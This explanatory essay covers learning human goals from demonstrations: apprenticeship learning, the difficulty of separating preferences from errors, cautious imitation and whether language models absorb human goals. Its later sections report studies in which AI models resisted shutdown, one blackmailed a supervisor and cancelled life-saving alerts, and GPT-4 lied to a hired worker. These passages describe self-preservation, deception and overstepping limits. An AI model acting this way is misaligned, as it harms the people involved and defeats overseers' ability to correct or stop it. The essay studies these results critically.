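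Here ψ is a mixture of policies, μ(ψ) its feature expectations and μ\_E the expert's, and "smallest" means over all allowed weights w.

Suppose there are two features, keeping clear of other cars and making good time, and the expert scores (0.5, 0.5). Another policy scores (0.7, 0.6). Its advantage over the expert is 0.2w₁ + 0.1w₂, which equals 0.1 + 0.1w₁ because w₂ = 1 − w₁. The policy is better than the expert by at least 0.1 whatever the weights, and by 0.2 if only the first feature counts. A learner that matches features would ignore this policy, or balance it with a worse one, and would earn a reward of 0.5, the same as the expert.

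A mixture of policies can do even better. Suppose a third policy scores (0.4, 0.9), which is worse than the expert when only the first feature counts. But a learner that follows the second policy on five trips out of six and the third on the remaining one averages (0.65, 0.65), which beats the expert by 0.15 for any weights. If only good time matters, though, the mixture scores 0.65, while the third policy alone would score 0.9.

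Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward weights that make that policy do worst compared with the expert's. The value of the game, v\*, is never negative. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent chooses first. The learner then knows the reward and can choose the best policy for it, which is at least as good as the expert's.

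Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy's feature totals with the expert's. It then reduces the weights, most of all on features where the policy did well compared with the expert, so that the other features count for more in the next round. At the end, the learner mixes the policies from all rounds in equal parts. With 15 features and an allowed shortfall of ε(1−γ) = 0.1, the proofs require about as many rounds for this algorithm as for the 2004 method. With 1,000 features, they require about 28,000 rounds for this algorithm and more than a million for the 2004 method.

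Syed and Schapire compared the two methods on a simulated three-lane highway with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
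| "Fast" | 2004 method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| "Fast" | Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Bad" | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| "Bad" | 2004 method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| "Bad" | Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The learner that had no expert to watch crashed less than the one that watched the fast driver, because a learner with an expert must never do worse than that expert. The true reward might be speed alone, and the fast driver was already at top speed, so a learner that slowed down to avoid a crash might do worse than her. For the same reason, v\* is zero here, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the drop from 1.1 collisions to 0.5. After watching the bad driver, the learner drove just as it did with no expert, so she contributed nothing. The improvement came from the designer, who had told the learner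 that speed is good and that collisions and grass are bad.

### Where the extra knowledge runs out

If the designer isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including it twice, once with its sign reversed. In the earlier example, the expert would then score (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and the better policy (0.7, 0.6, −0.7, −0.6). That policy scores 0.2 lower than the expert on the third feature, so the learner can no longer safely prefer it. When every feature appears in both forms, v\* is always zero and the learner goes back to copying the expert.

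Even with the right signs, the learner's gain is only in what the features measure. The expert may have scored 0.5 on good time because her passenger had a bad back, and a learner without a feature for comfort would count her consideration as a fault. Syed and Schapire's theorem subtracts an allowance for such errors from the guaranteed gain. If the features can misjudge a state's reward by 0.05, the allowance in the example is 0.1, because they could overstate the learner's reward and understate the expert's at the same time. This allowance cancels the whole advantage of the policy that scored (0.7, 0.6).

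The method also corrects only one kind of mistake, which is getting less of everything than one could have. Many human mistakes are bad trade-offs instead. Suppose Anna stays up late drinking coffee and scores 0.8 for a pleasant evening and 0.3 for sleep. If every other policy gives her less of one or the other, v\* is zero, and the learner can't safely depart from her balance, even if she regrets it every morning. To do better, it would have to know that she weighs the two wrongly.

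### Which of Anna's habits are mistakes?

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano argues that this is the main difficulty in surpassing people and that more data would not remove it. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem but considered it wide open.

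With that table, the machine can predict perfectly that Anna will make coffee at ten at night and lie awake until two. But a perfectly accurate model of Anna only allows the machine to imitate her. To help her do better, it also needs a model of her errors, which determines which parts of her behaviour it discards. Engineers can't use accuracy to choose this model of her errors, although they normally improve models by making them more accurate.

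The usual model treats errors as random noise. If Anna makes coffee on nine evenings out of ten and decaf on the tenth, the exponential rule that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers implies that her reward for coffee is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. This inference is reasonable if the decaf was a slip. But if her coffee habit is the mistake, each repetition strengthens the machine's wrong conclusion that coffee is better for her.

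Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally. He doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. Given his argument, anyone who expects better prediction to produce a good error model needs to justify that expectation, though the argument doesn't prove that such a model is impossible.

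### Five explanations of the same coffee

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized a similar worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. A pair (p, R) fits a person with policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the machine already knows π completely.

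Many pairs fit. If Anna drinks coffee at eight in the morning and again at ten at night, these five all predict exactly what she does:

| Planner | Reward | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well, but forgets how long caffeine lasts | Likes coffee and wants to sleep | Serve coffee in the morning and decaf at night |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Anna does, 0 for anything else | Serve coffee both times |
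| Does what Anna does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Anna does, 0 for anything else | Keep coffee from her both times |
| The first planner, with its reward reversed before use | Dislikes coffee and wants to lie awake | Withhold the morning cup and keep her up at night |

Any reward can be paired with some planner to fit Anna's behavior. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found is milder, because a machine can resolve much of it by watching an optimal expert in enough different environments. Watching Anna in more environments doesn't help, since all five pairs imply the same behavior in every environment.

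When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits Anna produces her policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows of the table can each be built from her policy with a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The last row needs only two more minus signs than the first. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't rule out the empty explanations or distinguish Anna's wishes from their exact opposite.

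The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can express these operations briefly, because someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is false, the pairs tie on simplicity, so simplicity still doesn't select the first row.

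A reasonable objection is that a few desires and weaknesses may be a very compact way to generate a lifetime of actions. The shortest program for Anna's policy might then contain her desires and her forgetfulness as separate parts, which someone inspecting the program could find.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider something close to this in a poker example. Alice holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two rewards are opposites but lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, an inspector could check whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, as long as its variables meant what their names suggest. A brain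 has no such labels, so the inspector would first have to work out which part is a desire.

### Added assumptions and other evidence

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not derived from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. The problem may still be solvable, but someone has to supply such assumptions to the learner. Bayesian methods such as Ramachandran and Amir's already let a designer specify in advance which rewards are likely, but here the designer also has to specify which planners are likely.

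The robot can get some of what is missing by assuming only that people act for what they want slightly more often than against it. Suppose Anna's robot acts on the average of the rewards it considers possible, as in the paperclip example. If it gives equal probability to her true reward and to its opposite, the average is zero and the robot has no reason to do anything. If this assumption shifts the probabilities to 51% and 49%, the average is 0.02 times the true reward, and the best policy is the same as for the true reward.

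In the forum thread *IRL in General Environments*, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI protests that colleagues there are not trying to run IRL to find "the one true utility function". Another participant replies that a Bayesian machine would never become certain of one anyway. Acting under lasting uncertainty is a sound plan, but it works only if the starting probabilities already favour sensible explanations. The 51% assumption rules out a robot that torments Anna. It doesn't settle whether she forgets about caffeine or thinks the evening is worth a bad night, because she is mostly competent under both explanations.

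A machine might learn typical errors from examples instead. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Berkeley, discussed an attempt to learn people's biases and goals together. One of Shah's algorithms trains a neural network to predict policies from rewards, using policies whose rewards are known. Given a new policy, the algorithm searches for the reward that would make the network produce that policy. Another approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "a promising first try", starts with a planner that is close to noisily rational and adjusts it to fit the behaviour.

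*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, however poor the behaviour is. Like Shah's algorithm, it needs a collection of examples with known rewards. In a simulation, the programmer can look up the rewards because they wrote them, but for real people, somebody has to label what each person wanted. An annotator who marks Anna's evening coffee as a mistake has made the normative assumption for the machine. That may be acceptable, since people agree about many mistakes, but where they disagree, the machine will learn the annotators' view.

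According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), several earlier studies found that modelling people's uncertainty or errors improves reward inference. Those studies all treat the person's policy as fixed. The 2026 paper instead infers rewards from someone who is still learning. Changes in a person's behaviour could be useful evidence of what they value. If Anna gives up evening coffee after a month of bad nights, the old habit looks more like a mistake than a preference, although what she wants from her evenings might also have changed.

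Other kinds of feedback can also show a learner how to do better than the demonstrations. *Supervised Reward Inference* mentions work in which people label poor demonstrations as successes or failures, or say which of two they prefer. A bad driver may still recognise a better drive. If Anna prefers a trip that scores (0.6, 0.5) to one that scores (0.5, 0.5), the learner discovers that the first feature is good, which is information Syed and Schapire needed a designer to provide.

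But Armstrong and Mindermann's policy covers everything a person does, including what she says, so their result applies to Anna's comparisons as well as to her requests for coffee. If she asks for coffee at ten at night because she has forgotten about sleep, she may also say then that she prefers it. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about how a wrong model of the human affects AI systems, Anca Dragan discusses the field's move from written objectives to human feedback. Feedback is most useful when people judge better than they act, as Anna may the next morning. Trusting her morning answer over her evening one is itself an assumption, though Anna would probably endorse it.

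### The case for staying close

A robot that treats some of Anna's actions as mistakes also has a reason to overrule her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person's behaviour doesn't earn the highest possible score under the reward the robot attributes to her, the robot can raise the score by taking control of her behaviour. It will do the same if it has attributed the wrong reward, and it can then make larger mistakes than Anna's, whereas a robot that only copies her would only repeat hers.

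In *Against mimicry*, published on Arbital, Christiano explains the appeal of copying and then argues against it. He describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Such a machine won't make an elaborate plan to seize power unless its user would do the same in its place. This is an unusually simple reason to trust a machine, and it doesn't require anyone to define human values.

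His main objection is that a machine can't copy everything a person does, and a partial copy may be worse than no copy. A driver pulls out to overtake because she can judge the speed of the oncoming car. A machine that pulls out as she does but can't judge that speed is more dangerous than one that stays in its lane.

He is less worried that copying limits a machine to human ability. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he points out that the demonstrators can use AI systems themselves. A planner who designs a city with capable software sets a higher standard than one who works alone, and the copy could improve too. He thinks the more serious drawback is that imitation is often harder to learn than getting the job done. However, better tools do not correct the planner's mistaken aims, so they raise the level of skill the machine can reach without separating the planner's values from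 errors.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks for help when it isn't sure what the demonstrator would do. They wanted guarantees for an environment that never resets, where a mistake such as crashing a car can't be undone. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability.

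Suppose three models give the actions "left" and "right" probabilities of (0.7, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks the demonstrator to choose. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. Including the actions the demonstrator chooses when asked, no action is more than 1.3 times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator always chose. This factor approaches 1 as the models come to agree.

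Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop suiting them. Over 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,300 would require a recommendation, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The test favoured the imitator because the true agent was one of the roughly half a million models it considered.

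Their main theorem is that an event that is very unlikely when the demonstrator acts stays unlikely when the imitator does. In practice, the theorem's limit on how likely the event can become is extremely loose. With two actions, 1,000 steps, a starting probability of 0.1 for the true model and a cut-off (α) of 0.001 for the plausible set, the limit is useful only for events whose chance under the demonstrator is below about one in 10^346,000. It does cover things the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that someone has to choose the cut-off well and that the true demonstrator has to be among the models, a condition they consider infeasible in many real settings.

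A compromise is to let a machine pursue a reward but penalise it for straying from a learned copy of a person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* explains how this can fail. In an unfamiliar situation, a copy that is uncertain what the person would do gives some probability to actions she would never take. The usual penalty for an action is proportional to −ln q, where q is the probability the copy gives it. The penalty for something she would never do should be infinite, but if the copy gives it one chance in a thousand, −ln q is only 6.9, and a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty. The paper proposes a remedy that builds on the imitator that asks and changes the rule to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The machine can then choose the best of the things she might have done. For example, it could serve decaf on any evening when Anna might have, if it had some reason to think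 decaf was better.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the broadest claim for copying, that even very advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. It replies to six published arguments that they might. Most of those arguments describe how a subroutine inside the imitator could become dangerous. In the deceptive alignment argument, for example, a system with other goals behaves well only during training. Training a system to predict people does not by itself rule out such a subroutine, so part of the disagreement is about what training produces, not whether a faithful copy would be safe.

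A faithful copy may not be safe either. A commenter on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people are unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that copies of them would be too. A machine that works faster than its user, or in thousands of places at once, will meet such circumstances more often than she does. An imitator that asks its user when unsure may be asking about a situation she has never faced.

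## Do language models trained on human writing take over human goals?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the most widely used imitators of people. They learn mainly by predicting what people write. Stuart Russell argues that they may pick up the writers' goals and pursue them for themselves. This would repeat the coffee problem, but without an engineer choosing the wrong reward. In tests, some models have resisted shutdown or blackmailed the person who planned it, though the tests don't show that this behaviour comes from human writing.

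### Every word is a decision

Russell's *Written Testimony* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee describes training language models as a form of imitation learning. Each word a person writes is a decision to use that word in that context, and the model learns to imitate those decisions. But people choose their words to serve larger goals, such as winning an election, selling something or persuading somebody to marry them. Russell calls each such goal a "mode" of writing. A multilingual model learns a separate mode for each language even when its training data mixes them, and he thinks it reasonable to expect a model to learn separate modes for different goals too. Once something in a conversation activates a mode, the model will tend to choose words that serve that goal.

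A little probability shows how this could happen in a program that only predicts text. The next word depends on what the writer is after:

P(next word | text) = Σ_g P(g | text) · P(next word | text, g)

Here g is a goal the writer might have. Suppose 1% of writers want to break up a marriage, and they are 200 times as likely as other writers to produce the conversation so far. The probability that the writer has that goal is then (0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × 200 + 0.99), or about 0.67. Nobody programs a model to do this calculation, but a model that predicts such conversations well has to give roughly the same answers. The model's own replies become part of the text, so one declaration of love makes another more likely.

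Russell's example was "Sydney", a pre-release version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sydney told the journalist Kevin Roose for pages that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, even though he kept trying to change the subject. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five prompts and then clearing the model's memory of it. This would remove a goal that existed only because of the text of that conversation, but not a goal that the model brought to every conversation. Sydney's declarations are weak evidence that it had a goal of the second kind.

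In 2023 Russell said only that models "may" be forming their own objectives. He expected these to be inconsistent, so that a model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. He was more definite a year later in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to safety researchers (Russell 2024). He argued from Occam's razor that when a machine learns to imitate a system that has goals, the simplest result is something that resembles the process behind the data. He concluded that models will contain human goals and pursue them "on their own account". His only example was again a machine that tries to get people to marry it.

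### Painting the wall and drinking the coffee

If imitation passes on human goals, it might align machines with people by accident. Russell considered this in an April 2023 talk, which New Savanna's *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023) partly transcribes, and concluded that "Imitation learning is not alignment." He said it depends on the goal. Goals he calls common, such as painting a wall or mitigating climate change, please everyone no matter who achieves them. Indexical goals, such as drinking coffee or becoming ruler of the universe, depend on who has them, and people have many such goals. Parfit called these two kinds agent-neutral and agent-relative aims.

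In the Senate testimony, he conceded that a model might properly pursue human-like goals on behalf of humans, but not for itself. For example, if Anna asks a model to write her job application, it should use everything it has learned from other applicants about sounding employable, but it shouldn't try to get the job for itself.

Even common goals can be unsafe, as Russell's example shows. In the 2024 talk, he described a machine that prevents climate change by eliminating the people who cause it. A human environmentalist has other aims that rule this out, and a model would have to learn those too. Imitation may do better here than a hand-written objective. Russell pointed out in the 2023 talk that the written record is full of people doing things and other people being upset about it, so a model trained on text about a goal is also trained on objections to it.

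### A predictor without a reward

An apprentice of the 2004 kind computes a reward and then optimises it. The first and largest stage of a language model's training, called pretraining, does neither. It adjusts the model to make this sum as large as possible over a huge collection of text:

Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Each term in a language model's training objective is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If the text says "Happy birthday" and the model gave "birthday" a probability of 0.5 after "Happy", the term is −0.69. At 0.9 it is −0.11. Training on this objective is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. The objective doesn't depend on whether the writer got what they wanted, so a love letter that worked counts the same as one that failed.

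Pretraining therefore leaves no list of reward weights to inspect, so an engineer has no explicit reward in which to replace "I" with "Anna". A language model also learns from millions of writers who wanted incompatible things, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned from one driver with one set of preferences.

Later training changes how the model behaves. Russell's testimony describes two further stages for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from thousands of conversations in which one paid participant plays the user and another plays a polite, helpful machine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, the system learns a measure of quality from the rankings, and training favours answers that score well. This stage introduces an explicit reward, but the reward comes from the raters' opinions of answers, not from the goals of the people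 who wrote the original text. According to Russell, RLHF makes unwanted answers rarer without eliminating them. Developers now also reward models for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, which gives a model a reason to get past obstacles that is unrelated to imitation.

### What the analogy requires

A language model is like the robot that keeps the last cup only if it steers towards an outcome by whatever means it has, including means it never read about. Writing like a person who wants something is not enough. Sydney kept making the same declarations of love after they had plainly failed, so it seems to have been repeating what lovers say more than pursuing what they want. The goal also has to belong to the model itself rather than to a character it is writing, since a novelist can write a convincing miser without becoming greedy. And it has to last from one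 conversation to the next and survive later training.

Occam's razor supports only the first of these conditions, and only weakly. In an interview a few days after his 2024 talk, published as *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (Bello, 2024), Russell warned that people keep assuming AI systems behave intelligently for the same reasons humans do, and keep finding that they were wrong. An early ChatGPT said that an elephant is bigger than a cat, but when asked which is not bigger, it replied that neither is bigger than the other. A person would have pictured the animals. If a model can imitate the answer without the mental picture behind it, it may also imitate an ambitious person's prose without the ambition. Russell's two positions are compatible, because he says nobody knows how these systems work inside. But this ignorance weakens the confident version of his argument.

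### Models that avoid shutdown

By February 2026, Russell was citing test results. At a conference in Paris, he said AI systems' behaviour was producing "flashing warning signals", according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026).

Survival is a good test of his argument, since nearly every human writer has wanted to stay alive. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines what he considers the most comprehensive study of whether models resist being shut down, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Schlatter's team gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the researchers told the model that running the command again would shut it down. They counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most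 capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Instructions made a large difference:

| What the researchers added | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| A clarification that this holds even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| A statement that shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

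Thorstad is not surprised by the high initial figures, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also notes that this was one study of one task in which nobody could be harmed, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4.

A follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is more informative about human goals. When they told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to request the next task, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the stated reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace the models and they would be wiped out. A fear of death copied from humans should have made them resist harder. The result counts against such a fear in these three models on this task, though a model might also comply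 because a stated reason makes the order look more legitimate.

The best-known result comes from a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model read fictional emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A commentary by LawAI, a legal think tank, reports that the model attempted blackmail 96% of the time when it learned that an AI with different goals would replace it. In 65% of simulations of another scenario, where the model controlled a company's emergency alerts, it cancelled alerts that would have saved a person's life.

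These are high rates for serious conduct, but the scenarios make the cause hard to identify. The essayist chorrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*, points out that the researchers had also given the model a goal, to promote American industrial competitiveness. A successor with different goals threatened that goal as well as the model's existence. The emails also supplied a secret and a deadline, as thrillers often do, so the model may have been following a familiar plot.

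Accounts of such tests can easily leave out the researchers' part, as an older story shows. In the Paris interview, Russell said GPT-4 lied on purpose when it told a hired worker that it was visually impaired to get past a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) calls the popular version of this story wildly misleading. The researchers' prompt had told GPT-4 to hire a human to make an account with a captcha-solving service, so the lie, though still worth knowing about, served a goal that came from the prompt.

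### Three explanations

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, gives an explanation similar to Russell's in a World Economic Forum podcast. He suggests that models may acquire human drives, including the wish not to die, because pretraining teaches them to imitate people. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study that fits this account fairly well. Models in the study acted to preserve other models, and the researchers suggested a general aversion to harming other agents as one possible cause. This fits Bengio's account because protecting strangers is common in human writing and does little to help a model finish its own task.

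The second explanation is that the model is playing a part that the scenario calls for. chorrocks attributes apparent self-preservation to pattern completion, shaped by science fiction and by what the researchers expect. This is also imitation, but of a character in a particular story, so the behavior should vary with the story. Russell's "modes" are similar, because a conversation has to activate them.

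The third explanation relies only on the incentive that Russell described for a robot with a fixed objective and an off-switch, not on a human drive. A speaker in Canada's Parliament, in remarks recorded by openparliament.ca, applied it to any sufficiently intelligent system with a task to accomplish. Reinforcement learning could strengthen this incentive by rewarding models for finishing tasks. Thorstad objects that a model may have several goals, some of which may conflict with survival. If finishing the maths is worth 1 to a model and following instructions is worth 2, it will let the user switch it off.

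The explanations predict different results if researchers change the tests:

| Change to the test | Copied human drive | Role-play | Incentive to finish tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model nothing to finish | It still resists | It resists if the story still calls for it | It stops resisting |
| Make shutdown the best way to complete the task | It still resists | It depends on the story | It shuts itself down |
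| Remove the secrets, deadlines and villains | Little change | Resistance falls | Little change |
| Test the model before and after reinforcement learning | It resists before | It resists before | Resistance appears or grows afterwards |

The second row is based on a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses. Under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens after shutdown will press its own shutdown button. Few people would shut themselves down whenever it helped with their work.

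A more direct experiment would train two models on the same text, except that stories about machines resisting shutdown would be removed for one of them. If both models resist shutdown equally, those stories aren't the cause. Removing the human fear of death from the text would be much harder, because it appears throughout writing on medicine, law and religion, and in most novels.

Blackmail does the same harm to the person whose email a model is reading, whichever explanation is right, but the remedies differ. Developers could use different training text to counter a copied drive or a familiar role, and clearer instructions may be enough if the model misread its task. If training rewarded the model for finishing by any means, developers would have to change the reward.
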